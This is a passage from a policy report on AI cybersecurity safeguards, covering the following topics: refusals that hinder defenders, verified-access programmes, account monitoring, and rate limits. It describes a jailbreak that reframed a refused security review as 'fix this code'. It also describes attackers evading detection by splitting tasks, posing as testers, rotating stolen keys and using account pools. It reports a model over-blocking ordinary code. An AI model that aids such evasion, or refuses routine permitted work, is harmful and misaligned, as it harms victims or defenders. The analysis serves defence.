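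The length of the delay is also unknown. Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, that changing models slowed the response. Hugging Face's account does not mention a delay, although the change must have taken some time. The company said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

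Few other victims could have switched to an open-weight model as easily as Hugging Face, which works with such models for a living. A hospital with no spare hardware and nobody able to run one would have had to read the logs by hand. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, makes the same recommendation in an article for the training organisation SANS, and warns that a process for requesting exceptions is not a fallback.

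### Complaints about Fable 5

Fable 5 drew complaints within days of its release. Security researcher Katie Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), described the Amazon jailbreak that led to the June export-control order. The researchers gave the model open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws, and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, after several manual steps, had scripts that tested the repairs.

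Moussouris objected that fixing bugs is defence. That is hard to dispute when users maintain the code themselves, but less clear when the code is somebody else's, because attackers already use AI to turn patches into exploits.

Developers who were not doing security work also complained. it-daily's *False Positives* describes reports that Fable 5 blocked ordinary programming in C, C++ and Rust, or passed it to an older model, when files contained words such as "unsafe" or "hook". In Rust, "unsafe" is a standard keyword for code that the compiler can't fully check.

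In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer also complains about Anthropic's newer safeguards. The engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for easy security improvements to a product they work on. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line repair, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer could have applied for verified access, but objected to waiting days for an answer and handing over a passport. A senior engineer can write one line by hand, so this block probably delayed the fix by only minutes. The engineer's more serious complaint is that the safeguards also hinder checking whether a newly published exploit would work against the product, which can be urgent.

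Some approved users find the models unpredictable because the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal another, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). In the same article, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says a researcher can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it.

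Anthropic knowingly accepted such false positives when it widened the safety margin, and it promised to reduce them over time. According to its early data, relayed by Tech Jack Solutions, the classifiers moved fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions to another model. That average is a poor measure of the effect on defenders. If security work made up 5% of sessions, the classifiers could have interrupted almost all of it and still moved fewer than 5% of sessions. The complaints are no better a measure, because people whose requests go through have no reason to write about it.

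### Export controls on intrusion software

Security researchers had objected to a broad rule against attack tools once before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use technologies should need an export licence. In December 2013, after companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, its members added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections, and that also takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls applied to products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not to the software itself.

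Many ordinary exploits fit that definition, so an explanation of how to write one could need a licence. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada. The department also proposed to refuse licences by default for products with zero-day exploits, which target flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

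Researchers replied that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign maintainer, or even to discuss an exploit with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. The department received more than 260 comments and dropped the draft. The United States then sought to renegotiate the controls themselves with the other members, with Moussouris as one of its technical experts.

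In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. They also narrowed the controls on software by changing broad wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The eventual US rule, which took effect in March 2022, lets companies export most of these products to most countries without applying for a licence, with tighter limits for some governments. Exporters must still apply for a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product without the system owner's permission.

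The episode strongly suggests that a definition based on what software does will cover defenders' tools as well as attackers'. It is poor evidence of how much harm that does, because the American draft never took effect and most of the harm was only predicted. At least one loss did occur in 2015, when HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the controls was difficult to comply with. The fix is also harder to copy for AI, because an exporter can ask who its customer is and what the product is for, while a classifier usually receives only the request.

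### What to measure

A developer measuring how much its safeguards hinder legitimate security work would start with the false-positive rate for each task, such as reading logs or validating an exploit. It could take a random sample of requests, including those it had allowed, and ask security experts to judge which were legitimate. For exploit work, the experts can't tell from the text alone, so the developer would have to contact some of the users and ask for proof of permission. It should report results for whole jobs as well as single requests, since one block can end an agent's run. Bianco advises security teams to record how often models refuse them, which would give outsiders figures to compare with the developer's.

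A false positive matters most if it delays a fix. The delay to measure is the extra time between learning of a flaw and having the repair in place. For a flaw that attackers can already exploit, the cost is roughly:

extra break-ins = unrepaired systems × extra days × daily chance of a break-in on each system

Suppose 2,000 clinics use the same booking software, a block delays its repair by two days, and each clinic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in on any day. The delay then causes 0.4 extra break-ins on average. If only one clinic uses the software and the delay is ten minutes, the expected number of extra break-ins is close to zero. The two cases would look identical in a count of refusals. A developer could estimate the delay by narrowing its safety margin for randomly chosen accounts, on low-risk work such as fixing known flaws, and comparing their repair times with those of other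 accounts.

Counting the users who leave for open-weight models can overstate the cost of blocking, because some leave for other reasons. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, thinks restrictions are pushing law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models, according to InternetUA. But Paolo Stagno, technical director of the exploit dealer Crowdfense, says his company already finds and exploits vulnerabilities on its own machines to keep the material under its control. An unpublished flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so Crowdfense might avoid hosted models even if they never blocked its requests. A developer could compare how many accounts leave soon after a block with how many similar accounts leave without one. The result also matters for safety, because the developer can't monitor users who have left.

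The benefit of blocking is the attacks it prevents, which are much harder to count than its costs. An attacker whose request is blocked may reword it or use another model and still carry out the attack. Developers could track what blocked accounts do next, but they can't see what those users do on other services. Researchers could instead have professional red teams attack test networks, giving some teams the hosted model without safeguards and others the best open-weight model. The difference in success between the two groups would be a rough upper limit on what blocking can achieve against attackers of that skill.

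### Whether blocking hurts defenders more than attackers

Campbell and colleagues, Bianco and techtipsy all argue that blocking burdens defenders more than attackers, because attackers can choose a model that won't refuse. Bianco goes further and concludes that blocking doesn't penalize attackers at all. Attackers do have capable alternatives. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model's security skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

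How much an attacker loses by switching from a restricted model to an open one depends on the task. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. An attacker who can't get Mythos 5 therefore loses almost nothing when searching for flaws but a good deal when building exploits. Some attackers also pay illegal resellers for access to closed models, which they would have little reason to do if open models worked as well for them.

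Defenders can download the same open models as attackers. GLM-5.3 scored 72.1% on CyberBench, well above Opus 5.5 without verified access and only slightly below Opus 5.5 with it. Blocking burdens defenders less because they lack alternatives than because the alternatives are hard to use. An employer may forbid a Chinese model, or the team may not have suitable hardware. Attackers need hardware too, but they have no compliance department and can choose when to start. Defenders often find out in the middle of an incident that a model will refuse their requests.

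Blocking can also favour defenders if the developer gives some of them a stronger model than attackers can get. The organisations with access to Mythos 5 are better equipped than a criminal with GLM-5.3, at least for building exploits. Independent researchers and small companies without that access may have neither the best model nor the means to run a substitute.

The claim is therefore fairly convincing for log analysis, hardening and searches for flaws that open models can also find, where blocking slows defenders and does little to hinder attackers. It is much weaker for exploit development with the strongest models. This judgment rests on test scores, because there are no good public figures for how many repairs blocking has delayed or how many attackers gave up after a refusal. The student competition could have filled a small part of this gap. Campbell and colleagues describe comparing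 each team's refusal rate with its score, which might have shown whether refusals went with worse defence, but they do not report the result.

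## Verifying defenders and giving them wider access

A security tester and a criminal can send the same request, so a developer may learn more by checking who sent it than from the request itself. OpenAI started a programme on this basis in February 2026. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the model, the user, and the evidence that the user can be trusted. Policy researchers call this approach differential access. The options in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) range from promoting defenders' access to denying access by default.

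An identity check does not show whether a system's owner has agreed to a test. Anthropic asks companies' own red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But a team confirms this only when it applies, so Anthropic has to trust the team to get approval for each test after that.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two programmes. Project Glasswing let organisations that secure critical software use the Claude Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable at security work. The original Cyber Verification Program relaxed restrictions on other Claude models for vetted teams. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic combined them into one programme with three tiers. Every tier includes Mythos, so higher tiers permit riskier work but don't provide a stronger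 model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
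| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target decision time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Main security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Red Team controls plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

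From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login, such as a physical security key, and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. An API key lets software use the model without a person logging in, so anyone who copies the key can use the account.

For Defense Access, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and businesses for their registration details. An in-house red team applying for the next tier must also prove that its employer has a security programme, for example with an ISO 27001 certificate. The team must name its leader and provide professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report. A testing firm can qualify with one strong proof in its own name, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

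Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, because Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators.

Anthropic retains approved users' data to look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can avoid this retention for internal work. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. These bans cover some legitimate work, since companies pay testers to find out whether a website can survive a denial-of-service attack. Approved users may also encounter blocks on work that their tier allows.

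The best evidence for giving defenders this much access comes from Glasswing, whose partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Reuters. But defenders still have to repair what they find. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October, when it launched a wider security effort, that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### OpenAI and Google

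OpenAI's programme now has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI also varies the models by tier.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
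| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Access with separate approval |

A defender with Blue alone therefore gets no wider access to OpenAI's newest models, although OpenAI says it is working to extend Blue to Astra. OpenAI's rules forbid dual-use work without permission or "in excess of granted authorization", which is close to Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack.

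Organisations apply for Daybreak by completing a form and a business check by the identity company Persona, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI then decides which tier they qualify for. The Red tier requires single sign-on, and by default GPT-6 Cyber's API accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. Approval does not change how long OpenAI keeps an organisation's data.

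Google's Fairwind Program is for organisations and lets them use Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber with CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reports more than 650 partners and says Google gives priority to governments, critical infrastructure and core technology platforms. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks applicants' security history and ethical record, and partners must track their employees' use. Partners may simulate authorised attacks, reverse-engineer software and analyse malware. Google sets no deadline for deciding on applications. Its other cloud customers can use CodeMender with publicly available models.

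### Four applicants

A large bank's security team should have little trouble getting access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and if the bank's red team applies for the higher tier, the bank can use Defense Access while it waits. The red team can submit its testers' certifications and the cybersecurity section of the bank's annual report as evidence. After approval, every administrator in Anthropic's developer console counts towards the 75-seat limit. If the bank exceeds the limit, all its workspaces there lose access until it is back within it. The bank would need Specialized Access only for work such as attacking interbank transfer systems, and that review has no target date. OpenAI lists US Bank as a participant in its programme, and Google gives financial networks priority.

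A two-person testing firm can also get access, but it takes longer. If the firm has no CVE credit, accreditation or similar proof in its own name, Anthropic wants a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and evidence of a recent job. It also wants at least two testers with offensive security certifications, so both partners need one. The first approval covers only the firm's own systems. Testing for clients needs a second approval, which takes about a week, and Anthropic can remove a firm that starts without it. If the firm applies for one approval after the other, the target review times add up to about three weeks. It may save time by applying for client work as soon as it has Defense Access, but a hospital that needs a test within days will probably hire another firm.

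OpenAI does not let firms use ordinary Daybreak access for security services they sell. It directs them to a separate partner programme, where it reviews expressions of interest and contacts firms whose work it considers a good fit. Fairwind gives access only to a partner's internal security teams, so it seems unlikely to suit a small firm that tests other people's systems.

Anthropic can approve an independent bug-bounty hunter for Defense Access, with the same two-day target, if she has a paid plan, a suitable ID and a phone. This access covers bounty work within the bounty programme's rules. She can confirm that a flaw is real, but developing an exploit requires Red Team Access, for which individuals cannot apply. The limit could cost her money, because bounties often depend on how much damage the finder can demonstrate. She might get round it by registering a company and earning a CVE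 credit in its name, though meeting Anthropic's criteria does not guarantee approval.

With OpenAI, she can apply only for Blue. She needs a paid plan, two secure ways to sign in and at least one approved hardware key. She would then get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but not from Astra. Fairwind offers individuals no way to apply.

An incident responder who first applies for access during an incident will probably not get it in time. Anthropic's fastest target is two days, OpenAI gives no fixed time, and Google tells applicants to contact their account team. None advertises an emergency route. If the responder's employer already has Defense Access, an administrator can add her without a new application. Changing OpenAI's settings takes 10 to 15 minutes, and users of Codex, its coding tool, must also turn on Daybreak themselves. For a responder from an outside firm, Anthropic must also have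 approved the firm's client work.

Security controls can also cause delays. OpenAI makes individuals wait 48 hours to recover an account if they have lost their keys and other ways to sign in. A responder without access can still ask a standard model to sort alerts, or run an open-weight model as Hugging Face did.

### Institutions, identity papers and borders

The bank can get permission to develop exploits but the bounty hunter cannot, which supports the complaint that these programmes favour institutions. Early partners may also keep an advantage, since Reuters reports that existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access while a newcomer must show that it needs that tier. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for an early Mythos model. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend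 against AI-powered hacks* (2026) found that high prices and shifting access rules kept small and medium-sized companies from using the most advanced American models consistently. The experts Axios interviewed thought companies could defend themselves without those models.

Developers have some reason to prefer organisations to individuals, because an employer can check its staff, control their devices and discipline a tester who exceeds her permission. But an organisation with 75 approved users also has 75 people a thief could trick, and a researcher with ten years of published findings may be safer than a bank's newest recruit. Anthropic accepts public research as evidence of a red team's skill, so it could accept the same evidence from an individual, perhaps with tighter limits on what she may attack.

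OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to include smaller defenders. OpenAI wants to serve "legitimate actors large and small" and promises objective criteria. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic offers open-source projects free scans by its strongest models and has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. Anthropic also sends engineers to help infrastructure operators. This help suits the organisations that *Asymmetry by Design* calls low-maturity critical actors, such as a water company with hardly any security staff, which could do little with an exploit-writing model. It is much less useful to a researcher who wants to pursue her own ideas.

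Identity checks exclude some people. Willison (2026), in *14th April 2026*, reported that OpenAI verified individuals using a photo of a government ID. That is a problem for researchers who work under a pseudonym, perhaps because their government dislikes their findings. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and cannot approve users where it is unavailable, however good their records. Anthropic has said it intends to include both American and overseas organisations as it expands Glasswing.

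Governments can override such intentions. In June 2026 the Trump administration cut off access to Mythos 5, then let Anthropic restore it to a limited group of government-approved organisations. Former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), thought the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". That now looks too pessimistic, since Anthropic offers Mythos even to individuals it has verified. But a foreign hospital has little assurance that it would keep its access after another such order.

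### Stolen and misused accounts

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, because its safeguards are weaker. Hardware keys help against a thief who tricks a user into giving up a password, but much less against one who controls the user's computer after she has logged in. That is a good reason for Anthropic to require managed devices in its highest tier. Replacing API keys every week limits how long a stolen key is useful, but an attack run by a model can be over in less than a day.

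A dishonest security tester is harder to stop because her credentials are genuine. Background checks may find a criminal record, but they cannot show that she will attack only the systems she has permission to test. OpenAI accepts that models with weaker safeguards carry extra risk, from misuse or from the model's own behaviour, but argues that defenders need them before attackers automate their attacks at scale. This argument is strongest for work such as incident response, because a stolen account approved for that work is less useful to a criminal than one approved for exploit development.

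Approved users give up some privacy in exchange for access. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance. A penetration tester's sessions may reveal flaws that her client has not yet fixed, so the client should know that the developer keeps the session data. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store this data in cloud systems they control.

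### Companies deciding who may do research

Axios called the two developers kingmakers because their choices help determine which security companies and researchers can use the best tools. The developers also have a commercial interest in those choices, because both sell security products and a company that wants to build a rival product on their restricted models needs their permission. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model directly.

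OpenAI replies that it doesn't want to decide arbitrarily or centrally who gets to defend themselves, and it has proposed clear criteria and increasingly automated checks. But its current rules fall short of that. It considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could justify almost any decision, and its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic publishes much more specific requirements and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

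Automated checks also make mistakes. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts that the fault had affected. It apologised and told those users to reapply, but did not guarantee approval.

### What a legal duty could require

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to offer verified access, but a developer that promises it in its safety framework must keep that promise. Anthropic's decision times are targets on a customer help page, a much weaker commitment than a promise in a safety framework.

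A legislature could go further and require developers to consider applications for access fairly. It should not require them to approve particular people, because a developer would then have to give an exploit-writing model to someone it distrusted, and might be sued if that person misused it. Requiring fair consideration is more practical because the developer could still refuse. The duty could apply to any developer that blocks routine security work on a highly capable model while letting selected customers do it. A developer could avoid the duty by giving nobody access, but it would lose paying customers.

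The statute would need four main terms:

- **Criteria.** The developer would publish what it requires for each tier and relate each requirement to a risk. It would have to accept some alternative to an employer, such as a record of valid vulnerability reports.
- **Deadlines.** Two days for defensive work and two weeks for offensive work would be reasonable starting points, since Anthropic already aims for them. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would be dangerous. The applicant could instead get the tier below, as Anthropic's applicants already do if they qualify for it.
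- **Reasons.** A rejected applicant would learn which requirement she had failed to meet. US law already makes lenders give specific reasons for refusing credit, generally within 30 days. A developer could say that it was unable to confirm a certificate without revealing how it detects forgeries.
- **Appeal.** Someone who did not make the original decision would review it. The developer could still suspend a suspicious account at once, but it would owe the user a prompt review, especially if she was in the middle of a client's test.

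A two-day deadline would still be too slow for a responder who needs help tonight. The statute could require a decision within hours for anyone who can show that they work for the victim, for example by placing a code on its website. An intruder may also control the website, so the developer would also need to call the victim on a known number. Temporary access could cover reading logs and analysing malware but not developing exploits. It could expire after a few days unless the responder completed the full checks.

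Regulators would also need data to judge whether the process was fair. Developers could report how many individuals, small firms and large organisations applied, how many they approved and how long each group waited. They could also report how often approved accounts were stolen or misused, since a programme that approved everyone quickly would do well on the other measures.

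## Monitoring accounts and limiting how fast a model can be used

After checking a security tester's identity, a developer still has to monitor her account to learn what she does with the model. Limiting how fast she can use the model gives the developer's staff a chance to step in before an attack is over.

### What a filter cannot see

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group's software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude did 80 to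 90% of the hands-on work, at a peak rate of several operations a second. This sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the group.

Many people have a good reason to scan a network, but far fewer have a good reason to then try stolen passwords and copy out the customer database. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, and scored the risk of each from 0 to 100. The strongest marker of a dangerous account was lateral movement, or going from one compromised machine to the next. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Counting attack techniques was much less useful, since an espionage group scored 100 with 30 techniques while several low-risk accounts used more.

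The sample contains only banned accounts, so it cannot show how many honest users behave the same way. Penetration testers move through networks as part of their job, so a detector that relied on lateral movement alone would flag many of them.

Attackers also spread their work across accounts. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes Russian-speaking operators who used temporary email accounts to build Windows malware in one-off ChatGPT sessions, making small improvements each time. Any one session might have looked like ordinary debugging. Evidence from outside the conversations can connect such accounts. OpenAI (2025) matched a cluster of accounts to hacking groups that security companies were already tracking, partly because one registration address had reportedly also sent phishing emails. According to OpenAI's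 *Cyber Operation* (2025), the company linked other accounts to Russian-speaking criminals because the criminals posted evidence of their work on Telegram.

An account's list of targets can be even stronger evidence of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days with similar techniques. Few security testers take on 30 clients in a week. But a researcher checking whether open-source projects share a flaw might examine 30 of them, so the developer also needs to see whether the account is accessing live systems or only copies of the code.

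### From a flag to a ban

Suppose one account spends a night probing the booking systems of forty hospitals. The developer can notice this only if it has logged the account's requests, the model's answers and the commands the model ran, along with times, payment details and internet addresses. Automated tools then flag the account, since staff could not read all the logs. Some leads come from outside the company, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools.

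A human reviewer has to decide whether the account belongs to an attacker, a tester or a victim. A testing firm could show its contracts. A record of bug bounties would be weaker evidence, because one extortionist in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies it had broken into. If the attacker stole an innocent company's API key, banning that company would punish the victim and might cut off a service its customers rely on. Cancelling the key and calling the owner would stop the attack just as well.

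Short of a ban, the developer can slow the account down, stop the model from running commands, or ask the user for proof of identity. Anthropic bans users who fail to verify their identity after its systems detect signs of abuse. Banning one account warns the attacker to move to others that the developer has not found yet, which makes it hard to decide when to act. In the espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. That seems better than waiting to ban them all at once, because intrusions were in progress.

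A developer needs a procedure for giving warnings, whether or not the law requires them. It should first preserve the logs before routine deletion destroys them. Then it should work out which hospitals the attacker reached and call each one's security team on a published number, since an intruder may be reading the hospital's email. It should give the hospital the times, the attacker's internet addresses, the flaw involved and any stolen passwords, but not the whole transcript, which may contain other victims' data. It should also tell the police how confident it is and whether the user has offered an innocent explanation. If the Stored Communications Act turns out to cover chatbots, it would stop an American developer from volunteering the user's messages to the government except in an emergency or a few other situations. Anthropic notified organisations affected by the espionage campaign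 "as appropriate", so it may not have told all of the targets.

A developer should give a banned user reasons and a prompt, independent appeal, as it should a rejected applicant for verified access. The police may ask the developer to delay notifying a banned user. Whoever hears the appeal should be able to examine the contract for the test.

### What monitoring caught and how late

| Operation | What it did before Anthropic stopped it | How it avoided notice |
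|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful | Split attacks into small tasks and posed as security firms |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations | Worked under the key owner's name |
| French-speaking hacktivist, spring 2026 | Ran for a month, pursued 42 targets and got inside at least 14 | Rotated stolen keys and mixed its traffic with the owners' |
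| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Targeted about 50 organisations and found several unknown flaws in a security product | Tested those flaws on lab copies, as honest researchers do |

Monitoring stopped all four operations, but only after they had done damage. Anthropic does not say how long the espionage group was active before detection. Judging by the stolen keys, detection can take three weeks, which is a long time for attackers who work this fast. One ShinyHunters breach went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. A developer that reviews its flags once a week would be too late to prevent attacks like these.

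Bans often fail to keep people out. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a likely Russian influence operation also returned. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so any one developer may see only part of an operation.

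Developers sometimes cannot detect malicious use by monitoring their own accounts. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) described criminals who planned to attack many victims at once through a previously unknown flaw in a web administration tool. The exploit contained textbook-style comments and an invented severity score, which convinced Google that an AI model had helped to write it. Google did not think the model was its own Gemini. It found the exploit through its wider security work, which account monitoring could not have replaced, and told the software's maker. The tracker's November edition reports that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems in which several AI agents work together.

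OpenAI's latest threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), covers a Russian and an Iranian influence operation but no hacking. In August, the company banned a Cambodian scam network's accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

All of these reports are limited as evidence because developers can describe only the misuse they found. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, not typical. It found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models and credits their safeguards for making such work much harder. That may well be right, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if attackers had escaped notice. A developer could learn more by hiring testers to misuse ordinary accounts, without telling the monitoring team, and measuring how long the team takes to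 stop them.

### Limits by request, token, target and task

A rate limit caps what an account can do in a given period. The simplest version counts requests, but one request to an AI agent can start hours of work. Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, measures the work more closely. But a token limit also restricts a defender who needs the model to read a week of server logs.

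Limiting how many different live systems an account can probe in a day may be more useful for security. A limit of five wouldn't affect a tester whose only client is one hospital, but the user attacking forty hospitals would reach it almost at once. The developer has to work out the target from the commands the model runs, and an attacker can hide the target by relaying traffic through another machine. The developer could also set limits by task, allowing more log reading than exploits against live systems, but this depends on a classifier sorting the tasks correctly.

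Any limit on a single account is weak against someone who has thousands. The clearest evidence comes from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts and relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. If Moonshot spread the requests evenly, each account made fewer than six a day, which is fewer than many ordinary users make. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. *ChatGPT under attack?* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign.

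Hackers get round usage limits in the same way. Google describes automated systems that register accounts and replace them once their free trials are used up. An attack on a hospital needs far fewer requests than copying a model does, so an attacker can use a much smaller pool of accounts.

### What bans and limits cost each side

The figures in this example are invented. An attacker needs 2,000 runs of a model, on average, to find one usable vulnerability. The developer bans his accounts after 200 runs on average, and a replacement costs $50. He therefore goes through ten accounts:

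added cost = (runs needed ÷ runs before a ban) × price of an account = (2,000 ÷ 200) × $50 = $500

If each run costs $5, he also pays $10,000 to use the model, so the bans raise his costs by 5%. This will not deter someone like the criminal in Anthropic's September report who stole 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to get at least $1.5 million for it. An attacker who uses stolen keys may even spend less, because the keys' owners pay for the runs.

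The developer can raise the cost by banning sooner or by making accounts harder to replace.

| Runs before a ban | Price of a new account | Accounts needed | Added cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $50 | 10 | $500 |
| 20 | $50 | 100 | $5,000 |
| 200 | $1,000 | 10 | $10,000 |
| 20 | $1,000 | 100 | $100,000 |

Banning accounts after 20 runs would catch more honest users, because each account would be judged on a tenth of the evidence. Raising the price of an account is safer for them if it is done through identity and payment checks that they need to pass only once. However, those checks do little against stolen keys, because the thief is using the account of an owner in good standing.

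Now suppose the developer also limits every account to 500 runs a day. An honest team that wants to find a usable vulnerability in each of 15 programs before criminals do needs 30,000 runs, which would take 60 days under the limit. An attacker needs only one vulnerability, so he can run ten accounts at once and finish his 2,000 runs in a day. The developer bans each of his accounts after about 200 runs, so none of them reaches the limit. The honest team could also open more accounts, but its activity would then look the same to the developer as the attacker's.

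In this example the limit does almost nothing except delay defenders. Limits deter attackers more effectively when accounts are hard to replace, when the developer can recognise linked accounts and apply one limit to all of them, and when no open-weight model could do the same task. They are also useful when an attack depends on speed. If the three-hour cloud breach had depended on one account, and a limit had cut its speed to a tenth, it would have taken more than a day, long enough for a reviewer to look at the flag and call the victim.

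Defenders sometimes need speed too, as Hugging Face's responders did. Developers can reasonably keep strict limits on active work against live systems while letting users read logs and scan source code much faster. For the honest team in the example, a limit of 5,000 runs a day for verified users would cut the wait from 60 days to six.

### Client secrets and unpublished flaws

The logs that developers use to detect attacks can also contain defenders' confidential information. A penetration tester's session may include her client's passwords, a map of its network and a working method of breaking in, and her contract may forbid her to share them. A researcher's session may describe an unpatched flaw. Spy agencies may want to steal a collection of thousands of such sessions, so the developer should encrypt the logs, let few people read them, delete them on a schedule and keep them out of training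 data. It also needs a rule for reviewers who find an unpublished flaw. Normally they should leave disclosure to the researcher, unless she turns out to be an attacker.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not keep their prompts and answers. The developer can still filter each request as it arrives, but cannot compare it with earlier ones. The virology platform that Anthropic banned in May had used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners after the ban. Anthropic's own retention exemption for verified organisations covers only internal work, so firms that test for clients cannot use it for that testing, even though they hold the most secrets belonging to other people.

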